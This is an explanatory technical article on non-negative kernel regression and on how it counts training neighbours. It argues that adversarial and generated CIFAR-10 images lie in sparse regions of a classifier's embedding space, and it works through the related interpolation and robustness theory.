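# Adversarial and generated images in regions with few training neighbours

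## Images, embeddings and training neighbours

The training neighbours of an image are the images in a classifier's training set that lie closest to it once the classifier has turned each image into a list of numbers. Researchers use them to explain individual predictions and to spot inputs that a classifier is likely to get wrong. In *DeepNNK*, Shekkizhar and Ortega (2020) compared the training neighbours of real photographs, adversarial examples (images altered so that a classifier mislabels them) and images from a generative model. The adversarial and generated images had fewer training neighbours on average than the real ones.

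Non-negative kernel regression (NNK) starts from a fixed number of nearest training images, 50 in the published examples. It rebuilds the image under test as a weighted sum of these candidates and counts as neighbours only those with a weight above zero, so a low count does not mean that few training images lie nearby.

### From pixels to an embedding

The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so a computer represents it as a list of 3,072 numbers.

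A neural network passes that list through layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. The last layer turns its input into ten scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The list that enters this last layer is the image's embedding. In ResNet-18, a common network for such work, it has 512 entries. Training adjusts all the layers so that the last layer, which can only draw flat boundaries, separates the classes. Images of the same class therefore tend to have embeddings that are close together.

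Raw pixel space has no such order. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), shows a portrait beside three altered copies: one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are the same pixel distance from the original, although the covering is obvious and the shift is barely noticeable. A copy of notes from the same course, *Cs231n Intro To Image Classification*, reports that a nearest-neighbour classifier on CIFAR-10 pixels is about 40% accurate because pixel distances largely follow backgrounds and colours. Shekkizhar and Ortega reached 97.3% with neighbours from a trained network's embedding. The two figures come from different neighbour rules, but the gap is so wide that the space searched probably accounts for most of it.

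Every layer of a network outputs a list of numbers that could be used as an image's embedding. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) gives the usual reasons for using the layer just before classification: earlier layers have far more dimensions, may capture the meaning of a picture poorly, and can mix features together in a way that makes similarity less meaningful.

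An embedding also reflects the classifier's mistakes. Shekkizhar and Ortega show adversarial images that are close to their originals in pixel space and that a viewer could not tell apart from them, but whose embeddings are far from those of the originals, in some cases in a region that belongs to another class. A statement about an image's neighbours therefore holds only for the space in which they were measured.

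### Adversarial and generated images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. The simplest way to make one, the fast gradient method, computes the small pixel change that raises the classifier's error fastest and applies it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) note in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that models can make these errors with high confidence, and that an example made against one network can fool another.

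A generated image is the output of a generative model, whether or not it was meant to deceive. Diffusion models, the best-known family today, learn to reverse a process that gradually turns training images into noise. They make a new image by applying this reversed process to fresh noise.

Adversarial images are made to cause classifier errors, while generated images are made to resemble the training data. Neither kind comes from the process that supplied the training photographs, and both may land where those photographs are sparse. An attack changes a picture in a direction that natural variation rarely takes. A generative model fills in the space between its examples. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) shows small artificial data sets on which a suitably smoothed diffusion model places new samples in regions that contain no training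 points. A measure of how the training data are distributed around an image could in principle detect both kinds.

*Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) applied multiLID, a method based on neighbour distances and originally developed to detect adversarial examples, to images generated by diffusion models. The method worked poorly on raw pixels, so the experimenters first extracted features with an untrained ResNet-18. Using the same method on both kinds of image does not show a shared cause, since two images can get the same score for different reasons.

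### The manifold hypothesis

Descriptions of images as "between" or "away from" the data usually assume that the data have an overall shape. A manifold is a surface, possibly curved, that looks flat from close up, like the two-dimensional surface of the Earth in three-dimensional space. The manifold hypothesis is that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface in the high-dimensional space of all possible pixel arrays. The dimension of that surface, called the intrinsic dimension, is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary and still look natural.

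In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Pope, Zhu and colleagues call the hypothesis controversial and repeat two arguments for it from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. The first is that images are locally connected, because small changes in contrast or brightness turn any natural image into a similar one. The second is that natural images occupy only a tiny part of the space, because randomly drawn pixels almost never form a meaningful picture. Pope, Zhu and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimension from the rate at which neighbour distances grow. Their estimates for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, range from 26 to 43, compared with 150,528 numbers per image. For CIFAR-10, they got 13 using three neighbours per image and 26 using twenty.

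Estimates differ between methods by much more than that doubling. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on 6,742 handwritten images of the digit 1 and got estimates from about 8 to about 85. For pictures of a sculpted face that varied in only three respects (two for the camera, one for the light), the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 26. The low estimates are more plausible in both cases, but there is no known answer for photographs to check them against.

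It is also uncertain whether images lie on a single surface. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) reports that intrinsic dimension differs from class to class, which fits a collection of separate surfaces better than one. Farghly and colleagues consider a single true manifold too rigid an assumption for many real data sets, since several different surfaces can pass through the same finite set of points. "Off the manifold" therefore has more than one definition. As a working picture, many researchers hold that adversarial examples lie just off the surface.

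### Distance, similarity, kernel and hull

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, treated as points. To calculate it, we subtract one list from the other entry by entry, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The distance between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is √(9 + 16) = 5.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths, and runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can pick different nearest neighbours. By Euclidean distance, (4, 3) is nearer to (3, 4) than (6, 8) is, at 1.41, but by cosine (6, 8) is nearer because it points in exactly the same direction as (3, 4). Users of neighbour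 methods commonly rescale every vector to length 1 first. Both measures then rank neighbours alike, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

A kernel is a function that takes two points and returns a similarity equal to their dot product after some fixed transformation. Shekkizhar and Ortega use ½(1 + cosine), which ranges from 0 to 1. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it gives ½(1 + 0.96) = 0.98. The transformation rescales each vector to length 1, puts a 1 in front, and divides everything by √2. So (3, 4) becomes (1, 0.6, 0.8)/√2 and (4, 3) becomes (1, 0.8, 0.6)/√2, and their dot product is again 0.98. A method that rebuilds an image from its neighbours "in kernel space" adds and subtracts these transformed vectors.

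The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and has no dents or holes. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. It is also the set of all weighted averages of the points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. For example, the hull of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) is a triangle. The point (1, 1) lies inside because it equals half of the first corner plus a quarter of each of the others. No such average equals (3, 3), so that point lies outside.

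### Three questions about support

How well the training data support an image depends on how far away the nearest training images are, whether they surround the image or lie to one side of it, and how well a combination of them reproduces it. A drawing in the plane shows how these three properties differ, with the image under test at (0, 0) and a few training images around it.

| Training images at | Distance to the nearest | Surrounded? | Left over after the best weighted average |
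|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1 | yes | 0 |
| (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5), (0, −5) | 5 | yes | 0 |
| (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | no | 0.8 |
| (1, 0), (0.28, 0.96), (0.28, −0.96) | 1 | no | 0.28 |

The training images in the wide ring are five times as far from the test image as those in the tight ring, but their best average reproduces it just as exactly. In rows 3 and 4, every training image is at distance 1, as in row 1, but they all lie on one side of the test image. In row 4 they almost surround it, and their best average misses it by about a third as much as in row 3.

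A test image can have excellent support from only a few contributing neighbours. Two training images at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), for example, would reproduce the test image perfectly, and so would a single exact duplicate.

Ma and colleagues construct an example in which a normal and an adversarial point each have 50 neighbours within the same radius, the same mean distance to them (0.19) and the same density of data around them (0.92). The neighbours are arranged differently, and the points differ on a measure of how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, which is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

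### High dimensions

The plane misleads in two ways. First, a new point is less likely to be surrounded by the others as the number of dimensions grows. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. A new point almost surely falls outside the convex hull of the others unless their number exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, which is some 50 points for 20 dimensions and about eleven trillion for 100. On 10 randomly chosen entries of a pretrained ResNet-18 embedding, 92% of the CIFAR test images lay inside the hull of the training images. On 20 entries 21% did, and on 30 none did. In pixel space, according to *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull, by 10% of its diameter on average.

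Whether a test image lies inside the convex hull of the training images depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds the data, not on the data's intrinsic dimension. Even a curve can wind through hundreds of dimensions. Rescaling embeddings to length 1 puts them all on the surface of a sphere, where no point lies inside the hull of the others. Strictly speaking, training images therefore surround almost no test image, real or fake. Comparisons between kinds of image must instead use measures of degree, such as how many directions the neighbours come from and how much they leave unexplained.

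The second problem is that distances become more alike, relative to their average, as the number of dimensions grows. A squared distance is a sum with one term for each dimension. When the m terms are independent, large and small ones increasingly cancel out as m grows, so the average distance rises with √m while the spread around it stays about the same. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives from this that the spread relative to the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. For coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, the formula gives a relative spread of about 41% in 3 dimensions and 4% in 300. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, sampled 10,000 such distances in 300 dimensions. None was below 20, and most were around 25.

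This effect, called distance concentration, makes being the nearest neighbour less meaningful. If the closest training image is at a distance of 22 and the farthest at 28, a little noise can change which image is nearest. A few points slightly nearer the centre of the data, known as hubs, are also neighbours of a great many other points without being close to any of them.

It is less clear how much distance concentration affects real data. In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) found the effect in as few as 10 to 15 dimensions, but also found high-dimensional data without it. The simple formulas assume independent coordinates, whereas neighbouring pixels are strongly related and training arranges embeddings by class. Nielsen and colleagues did not see concentration in every case when they examined the internal representations of language models.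 If images have only a few dozen degrees of freedom, their distances should behave more like those in a few dozen dimensions than in 3,072, which would weaken the effect but not remove it.

A search for the 50 nearest training images always returns 50, even when they are all far away or the fiftieth is barely closer than the five-hundredth, and it gives no warning in either case.

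## How non-negative kernel regression selects and weights neighbours

A nearest-neighbour search ranks training images only by their similarity to the image being tested. If the training set holds ten nearly identical photographs of one truck, all ten may be among the 50 candidates, although nine of them add almost nothing to the first. NNK also compares the candidates with one another and gives zero weight to any that the others make redundant.

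### The algorithm

For a single image x, Shekkizhar and Ortega's procedure runs as follows.

1. Compute the embedding of x and find the k training images with the nearest embeddings. These form the candidate set.
2. Compute the kernel similarity between x and each candidate, and between every pair of candidates.
3. Find the non-negative weights with which the candidates best reproduce x in kernel space.
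4. Discard every candidate with weight zero. The number that remain is the neighbour count.
5. Divide each remaining weight by the sum of all of them, add up the results for each class, and predict the class with the largest total.

Step 3 is the core of the method. It minimises ‖φ(x) − Φθ‖² subject to θ ≥ 0. Here φ(x) is the transformed vector that the kernel assigns to x, the columns of Φ are the transformed vectors of the candidates, and θ is the list of k weights. Multiplying out the square gives

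1 − 2 θᵀK_x + θᵀKθ,

where K_x lists the similarities between x and the candidates, and K is the k × k table of similarities among the candidates. The 1 is the similarity of x to itself. Nobody has to compute φ, because only similarities appear. The middle term lowers the error when weight goes to candidates that resemble x. The last term raises it when weight goes to candidates that resemble each other, and this is what removes the redundant trucks.

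Shekkizhar and Ortega (2019), in *Neighborhood and Graph Constructions using Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, rule out negative weights because they argue that a neighbour with negative influence has no sensible meaning in typical uses such as estimating density or propagating labels. This constraint also explains why some candidates get zero weight. Ordinary least squares would usually give every candidate a positive or negative weight, but NNK sets a weight to zero when only a negative value would improve the fit.

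Two conditions identify the best weights. Let r = φ(x) − Φθ be the remainder, the part of φ(x) that the weighted candidates do not reproduce.

- Every selected neighbour has a dot product of exactly zero with r. In terms of similarities, K_PP θ_P = K_Px, where P is the set of selected neighbours.
- Every rejected candidate has a dot product of zero or less with r, so giving it a small positive weight could not reduce the error.

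Non-negative kernel regression keeps a candidate neighbour if it points towards a part of the query image that the other neighbours don't reconstruct, and drops it otherwise. The second-nearest training image can therefore get zero weight while the fortieth gets a positive weight.

The conditions determine the weights uniquely as long as no transformed candidate is a weighted sum of the others. If two training images have identical embeddings, the conditions fix their combined weight but not how to divide it, so one solver might report one neighbour and another two. Exact ties are probably rare, but CIFAR-10 contains near-duplicates, and Shekkizhar and Ortega show some among the neighbours that NNK selected. Numerical solvers also return tiny values in place of true zeros, so anyone who counts neighbours has to choose a cutoff. Shekkizhar and Ortega used 10⁻⁸ when they counted connections,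 and Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026) used 10⁻¹⁰ in *GraphNNK*, which applies the method to molecules.

The division in step 5 changes the prediction scores but not the count. Raw weights may not add up to one, and Shekkizhar and Ortega call the prediction from raw weights biased. Their bound on the method's expected error applies to the normalised version.

### Other neighbour rules

The plain k-nearest-neighbour rule gives each of the k candidates one vote, while the weighted rule makes each vote proportional to the candidate's similarity to x. Both rules ignore how similar the candidates are to each other, so ten copies of one truck get ten votes. Shekkizhar and Ortega describe these rules as a crude way of approximating x that keeps the k largest similarities and drops the rest. This choice is optimal only if the transformed candidates are all at right angles to each other, which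 near neighbours are not.

On CIFAR-10, with embeddings from a small seven-layer network, Shekkizhar and Ortega found that as k grew, the error of the weighted rule rose while that of NNK fell slightly. In their 2019 work, the average error across 70 public datasets with k = 30 was 16.3% for NNK and 18.1% for the weighted rule. NNK was the best of three methods on 44 of the datasets and lost on 17. Eleven of those losses were on a family of datasets in which some input dimensions contain only noise. Averaging over redundant neighbours helps there because it cancels some of the noise.

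Unlike voting, simplicial interpolation requires an exact reconstruction of x. It divides the region covered by the training points into simplices. A simplex in d dimensions is a solid with d + 1 corners, such as a triangle in the plane or a tetrahedron in space. The method finds the simplex that contains x and averages the labels at its corners, using the weights that reproduce x from those corners.

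Shekkizhar and Ortega, who developed NNK interpolation partly as an alternative to this method, note that it becomes impractical in high dimensions. A simplex in a 512-dimensional embedding has 513 corners, so 50 candidates could not form even one. The choice of simplex can also be arbitrary. In their example, four training points surround x, which lies on the diagonal that divides the four-sided figure into two triangles. Either triangle can be used, and in both cases only the two points at the ends of the diagonal contribute. NNK uses all four points in this example but, unlike simplex interpolation, does not guarantee an exact reconstruction.

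### When two candidates both stay

With only two candidates, the weights can be worked out by hand. Call the image under test i and the candidates j and k; in this passage k is the name of a candidate, not the size of the candidate set. If both candidates stay, the first optimality condition gives two equations:

θ_j + K_jk θ_k = K_ij

K_jk θ_j + θ_k = K_ik

Their solution is

θ_j = (K_ij − K_jk K_ik) / (1 − K_jk²)

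θ_k = (K_ik − K_jk K_ij) / (1 − K_jk²)

The denominator is positive for any two distinct candidates. Hence θ_j is positive exactly when K_ij/K_ik > K_jk, and θ_k is positive exactly when K_ij/K_ik < 1/K_jk. Both candidates stay if and only if

K_jk < K_ij/K_ik < 1/K_jk.

The more the candidates resemble each other, the closer K_jk is to 1 and the narrower the interval. If one of the inequalities fails, the less similar candidate gets weight zero, and the other gets a weight equal to its similarity to the image.

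Suppose K_ij = 0.9 and K_ik = 0.8, so their ratio is 1.125. The outcome then depends only on how similar the two candidates are to each other.

| | K_jk = 0.95 | K_jk = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for the ratio | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Least-squares weights, negatives allowed | 1.44 and −0.56 | 0.67 and 0.47 |
| NNK weights, raw | 0.90 and 0 | 0.67 and 0.47 |
| NNK weights, normalised | 1 and 0 | 0.59 and 0.41 |
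| Weighted k-nearest-neighbour rule | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.47 |
| Squared reconstruction error of NNK | 0.19 | 0.027 |

Candidate k is equally similar to the image in both columns. In the first, k nearly duplicates j and is dropped. In the second, k adds information that j lacks, and the squared error falls to about a seventh of its value in the first column. Candidate k is dropped once K_jk reaches 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The weighted rule gives the same result in both columns because it does not use K_jk.

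*DeepNNK* gives the upper limit of the interval as 1/K_ik, which is almost certainly a misprint for 1/K_jk. The inequality K_ij/K_ik < 1/K_ik only requires K_ij to be less than 1, which is true of any two distinct images, so it would exclude nothing. With K_jk = 0.95, the ratio of 1.125 would be below 1/0.8 = 1.25, and k would wrongly stay. The proof by Shekkizhar and Ortega (2019), in *Graph Construction from Data using Non Negative Kernel regression (NNK Graphs)*, has 1/K_jk, as does the condition given by Bolević and colleagues.

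### The polytope around the image

The condition has a simple geometric meaning for the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two points and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Let a be the distance from the image to candidate j, b the distance to candidate k, and α the angle between the two directions. Candidate k stays when K_ik > K_jk K_ij. Taking logarithms turns this into b² < a² + d_jk², where d_jk is the distance between the candidates. Since d_jk² = a² + b² − 2ab cos α, what remains is

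b cos α < a.

The bandwidth has cancelled out of the rule, which can be pictured as a plane through j, perpendicular to the line from the image to j. The rule keeps candidate k if it is on the same side of this plane as the image and drops it if it is on the far side, because k is then in roughly the same direction from the image as j but farther away.

Each selected neighbour has such a plane. Together, the planes bound a convex polytope (a region with flat faces and no dents) around the image. Shekkizhar and Ortega present NNK as a method that constructs this polytope and excludes all candidates outside it.

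They state the rule for any number of candidates, but it is exact only for two. Two small examples with the image at (0, 0) show that, with a third candidate, the method can select a candidate the rule excludes or exclude one the rule selects.

With σ = 1 and candidates at (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5) and (1.2, 0), the last candidate is on the image's side of both planes, so the rule would keep it. NNK gives the first two candidates a weight of 0.33 each and the last a weight of zero, because the first two together make it redundant, although neither does so alone.

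With σ = 10 and only two candidates, (2, 0) and (3, 5), the point (3, 5) drops out because it is beyond the plane through (2, 0). When (−3, −3) is added, all three stay, with weights of about 0.55 for (2, 0), 0.14 for (3, 5) and 0.37 for (−3, −3). The reconstruction now needs (3, 5) to balance the point on the opposite side.

The polytope is therefore a good guide to the kind of candidate that NNK rejects, and it becomes more accurate as σ shrinks, but it cannot replace solving the full problem.

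The "polytope around the image" is the region bounded by the planes. It always contains the image, even if the neighbours don't surround it, because the image is on the inner side of each plane. If all the neighbours are on one side, the region is open on the other. The convex hull of the neighbours is a different shape and may not contain the image.

### The cosine kernel as least squares

For CIFAR-10, Shekkizhar and Ortega used the kernel ½(1 + cosine), not the Gaussian. Write u for the image's embedding rescaled to length 1, and u_j for that of candidate j. Substituting the transformed vectors, (1, u)/√2 and (1, u_j)/√2, into the objective gives

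‖φ(x) − Φθ‖² = ½ ‖u − Σ θ_j u_j‖² + ½ (1 − Σ θ_j)².

The first term is ordinary non-negative least squares, which finds the non-negative multiples of the candidates' embeddings whose sum is closest to the image's embedding. The second term comes from the extra 1 and penalises weights whose sum differs from one. The sum can still differ from one if this improves the fit enough.

The right-hand column of the table illustrates this. Kernel values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 correspond to cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, which fit an image at (0.8, 0.6) with candidates at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without the penalty, weights of 0.8 and 0.6 would reproduce the image exactly, but they sum to 1.4. Requiring the weights to sum to one would give 0.6 and 0.4, which miss the image by 0.2 in each coordinate. NNK gives intermediate weights of 0.67 and 0.47, which sum to 1.13 and miss the image by 0.13 in each coordinate.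 The reconstruction error can therefore be above zero even when the candidates could reproduce the image exactly.

The planes of the previous section also apply approximately to the cosine kernel. For two points on the unit sphere at distance d, this kernel equals 1 − d²/4, which is nearly the same as a Gaussian kernel with σ = √2 when d is small. The two kernels differ for widely separated candidates.

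Shekkizhar and Ortega discuss a second cosine kernel, which measures the angle between two candidates at the image under test rather than at the origin. With that kernel, NNK reduces to locally linear embedding with non-negative weights, an older method that rebuilds a point directly from its neighbours' coordinates.

### Cost

After the search finds the k candidates, solving for their weights takes at most on the order of k³ operations per image. For k = 50, k³ is 125,000. Shekkizhar and Ortega note that a more careful solver needs about k times the square of the number of neighbours selected. Comparing one 512-entry embedding with all 50,000 training images takes about 25.6 million multiplications, so an exhaustive search takes far more computation than solving for the weights. Each image is a separate problem, so a computer can solve many in parallel.

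Orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard signal-processing technique, instead chooses neighbours one at a time, without a fixed candidate set. It takes the training image most similar to x, subtracts that image's contribution, then takes the image that best matches the remainder, recalculating all the weights after each choice. In Shekkizhar and Ortega's tests, a non-negative version produced the same connections as NNK but took ten times as long.

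### What the neighbour count depends on

The number of neighbours kept is never larger than k, but it can rise, fall or stay the same as k increases. Adding candidates cannot increase the reconstruction error, because the old weights remain available. Shekkizhar and Ortega measured the number of connections per point on 5,000 noisy points from a rolled-up sheet and on 1,000 handwritten digits, and in both cases it levelled off as k grew. *Efficient graph construction for image representation* (2020), which applies NNK to the pixels within a picture, likewise notes that a wider search window does not necessarily add connections. When k is too small, the candidate set may contain nothing in some directions, and the count then depends on the search as much as on the data. Counts obtained with different values of k can be compared safely only where both have levelled off.

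The choice of kernel can change which neighbours are selected and how they are weighted, even when the candidates stay the same. In the first of the two three-candidate examples above, the point at (1.2, 0) gets zero weight when σ = 1. When σ = 0.25, it gets about 1% of the total weight, and the number of selected neighbours rises from two to three. The cosine kernel has no bandwidth to adjust. Its transformed vectors have only one more entry than the embedding, so an embedding with d entries never needs more than d + 1 neighbours. This limit has no effect with 512 entries and 50 candidates, but it would with ten entries. The Gaussian kernel has no such limit because its transformed vectors have infinitely many entries.

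The choice of layer, or part of a layer, changes both the candidate neighbours and the similarities among them. In *Channel-Wise Early Stopping without a Validation Set via NNK Polytope Interpolation*, Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to tell planes from ships in CIFAR-10 and ran NNK separately on each of the five channels (the outputs of individual filters) in the layer before classification. Without regularisation, four channels had few zero entries, and images tended to have more neighbours there. In the fifth, most entries were always zero, and the same images had fewer neighbours, with little of the weight on neighbours of their own class. A neighbour count can therefore be interpreted only if the layer or channel it came from is known.

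The state of training also affects NNK, at least its predictions. When Bolević and colleagues replaced the final layer of a molecule classifier with NNK, accuracy at training epoch 90 rose from 77.9% to 82.7% with the version of the network that had scored best on held-out data. With the last version saved in training, NNK generally did worse than the layer it replaced.

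## The interpolation argument and the CIFAR-10 neighbour counts

Shekkizhar and Ortega regard a trained network as interpolating between its training images, and they argue that adversarial and generated images are an unavoidable result. They offer their neighbour counts on CIFAR-10 as evidence for this view.

1. Neural networks reproduce their training labels exactly, or nearly so, even when some of the labels are wrong.
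2. Any classifier that does this makes errors very close to every possible input.
3. A prediction that rests on few training images is less reliable than one that rests on many.
4. Adversarial and generated images have fewer training neighbours than real photographs.

The conclusion is that such images lie where training images are scarce, and that a classifier of this kind cannot avoid them.

"Interpolate" has two meanings in this argument. A classifier interpolates its training labels if it reproduces all of them. A method interpolates a new image if it predicts the image's label from the labels of the training images around it. NNK does both. If the test image is in the training set, NNK gives it a weight of one as its own neighbour and therefore predicts its training label.

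Few researchers would dispute step 1 for image classifiers. The other three steps rest on a theorem, an error bound and an experiment.

### Errors close to every input

Step 2 comes from *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018), a paper on why models that fit noisy labels perfectly can still predict well. It compares each classifier with the Bayes classifier, which always picks the more probable label and so makes as few errors as possible. The paper defines an adversarial example as any input on which the two classifiers disagree, whether or not anyone has altered it.

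Their Theorem 5.1 has three assumptions:

- Inputs come from a distribution with non-zero density throughout a bounded region of d-dimensional space.
- There are two classes, and at every point in the region each label has some chance of occurring.
- The classifier reproduces every training label and is consistent, which means that its chance of disagreeing with the Bayes classifier on a random input goes to zero as the training set grows.

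According to the theorem, for any positive distance ε and any probability below one, if the training set is large enough, every point in the region is, with at least that probability, within 2ε of an adversarial example.

The proof starts by covering the region with a finite number of balls of radius ε. Each training point has some chance of carrying the less probable label. A classifier that reproduces this label disagrees with the Bayes classifier at that point, so the point is an adversarial example. With enough data, every ball contains such a point. Any other point in the region lies in one of the balls, and is therefore within 2ε of an adversarial example.

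Consistency explains why the errors are hard to notice, although the proof doesn't use it. The errors' total probability shrinks towards zero even as they spread through the whole region. Belkin and colleagues point out that this matches experience with neural networks, where a targeted search easily finds errors that random noise seldom produces.

Suppose that three training images form a triangle. Those at (4, 0) and (0, 4) are correctly labelled "truck", while the one at (0, 0) is a truck mislabelled "frog". Simplicial interpolation gives the mislabelled corner a weight of 1 − (x + y)/4 at the point (x, y). This is more than half wherever x + y is less than 2, so the classifier outputs "frog" in a quarter of the triangle. The nearest-neighbour rule outputs "frog" in half of it. For the same example in d dimensions, Belkin and colleagues give the shares as 1/2^d for simplicial interpolation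 and 1/d for the nearest-neighbour rule. In ten dimensions, simplicial interpolation is still wrong in about 0.1% of the region, compared with 10% for the nearest-neighbour rule.

The theorem's implications for 50,000 photographs are less clear, because the training set may have to be enormous before every image has an error close to it. Pope, Zhu and colleagues estimated CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension at 13 and 26. Splitting each of 26 directions in half gives about 67 million cells, or more than 1,300 for each training image. With 13 directions there are 8,192 cells and about six images in each, but every cell would need a mislabelled image, and half the width of the data is not a small distance.

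The proof also doesn't show how far each error extends. The only adversarial examples it identifies are the mislabelled training points. A classifier could satisfy the theorem and be right everywhere else, in which case an attacker would have to turn one photograph into an exact copy of a mislabelled one. Belkin and colleagues describe a "basin of attraction" around each wrong label. Their own methods produce such basins, but the size depends on the method.

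The assumption about noise is easier to accept, because a human labeller can mislabel any photograph, even one that clearly shows a truck. If such errors are very rare, though, the theorem requires even more data. It does not apply without label noise, so it cannot explain adversarial examples for a classifier trained on perfectly labelled, unambiguous images. Belkin and colleagues offer it as a possible mechanism and only conjecture that it is a general weakness of interpolating methods.

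### The cost of fitting noise

Theorem 5.1 establishes that errors exist but doesn't measure the damage they do. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) calculate that damage for regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. They assume that each training value equals a smooth function of the input plus random noise, and that the inputs are spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional cube.

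Their measure is the adversarial risk. For each new input, an attacker may move the input by up to a distance r and picks the spot where the prediction is worst. The adversarial risk is the average of the squared errors that result. Peng and Yang ask how low any method can keep this risk if it must pass through all n training values. Up to constant factors, the answer is the sum of three terms:

r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)) + the average, over positions, of the largest squared noise among training points within r.

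Here β measures how smooth the true function is. The first term arises because the true function changes when the input moves. The second is the ordinary error of learning from n examples. Methods that smooth out the noise also have these two terms. Only the third comes from interpolation, because an attacker can move the input to the noisiest training value within reach.

The size of the third term depends on n·r^d, which is proportional to the expected number of training points within the attacker's reach.

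- While n·r^d is close to zero, the extra cost is proportional to it.
- Once n·r^d reaches a constant size, the risk no longer goes to zero, however much data there is.
- When n·r^d exceeds a certain multiple of log n, the risk grows like log(n·r^d), and a method that always predicts zero would do better.

More training data can therefore make an interpolating method less robust, an effect that Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. The result holds for every method that fits the training data closely enough, including neural networks of any architecture. The extra loss of robustness disappears if the method is allowed to miss each training value by a margin of order √(log n), which is enough to ignore most of the noise.

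Simulations with one input variable show the same pattern. On 80 noisy points from the curve x³ − x, local polynomial regression, a smoothing method, had a median loss of 0.072 without an attack and 0.158 when the attacker could move the input by 0.05. The same attack raised the median loss of an interpolating variant, which passes through every training point, from 0.093 to 0.827. On another curve, where the attacker could move the input by up to 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points reduced the smoothing method's loss from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the interpolating method's from 1.233 to 2.246.

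Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, as the network fitted the training values more closely, its ordinary error rose by 14%. Its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04, although the second figure is imprecise (standard error 1.21). With seven predictors instead of two, the increase was smaller. The theory predicts this because points are farther apart in higher dimensions.

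That last effect makes it doubtful that the third term accounts for attacks on photographs. A common rule for CIFAR-10 attacks allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. If 50,000 points were spread evenly through a cube of only 13 dimensions, a box extending 8/255 of the cube's width in each direction from a new point would contain about 10⁻¹¹ of them on average. Real images are clustered, so the true figure must be higher, but it would have to be many orders of magnitude higher to matter. The theory describes the best possible interpolating method, and a real network may be much more fragile for reasons unrelated to noisy labels.

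For the neighbour argument, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. In this theory, training points within the attacker's reach cause the damage, which grows with their number. The danger is therefore greatest where data are dense, whereas the neighbour argument implies more danger where data are sparse.

### The NNK error bound

Step 3 has more direct support, in a bound that Shekkizhar and Ortega adapted from one for simplicial interpolation. The original, Theorem 3.2 of Belkin and colleagues, limits the average squared difference between the predicted and the true probability of a label. It is a sum of four terms:

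- a quarter of the probability that a new input falls outside the convex hull of the training data;
- a term that grows with the size of the simplices and with how quickly the true probability changes across them;
- a similar term for changes in the amount of label noise, multiplied by 2/(d + 2);
- the average variance of the label noise, also multiplied by 2/(d + 2).

With some further assumptions, the first three terms vanish as the training set grows, and only the last remains.

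The factor 2/(d + 2) comes from averaging. A prediction is a weighted sum of labels, Σ wᵢyᵢ. If the errors in the labels are independent and have variance σ², their effect on the prediction has variance σ² Σ wᵢ². For a point chosen at random inside a simplex with m corners, Σ wᵢ² averages 2/(m + 1). A simplex in d dimensions has d + 1 corners, so the average is 2/(d + 2).

NNK has no fixed number of corners, so Shekkizhar and Ortega use the expected neighbour count instead. The noise term is then proportional to 1/(expected neighbour count + 1). With the same factor of 2, the term is about 10% of the noise variance for an expected count of 20 and about 18% for an expected count of 10. Under this bound, a method that uses more neighbours on average has a better guarantee against noisy labels.

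The bound implies nothing about a particular image with a low count. It concerns an average over inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and adversarial and generated images do not come from that distribution. Theorem 5.1 shows that errors can be present everywhere without affecting such an average. The neighbour count also enters the bound only as an average over all inputs. A higher upper bound allows a larger error but does not show that one occurs.

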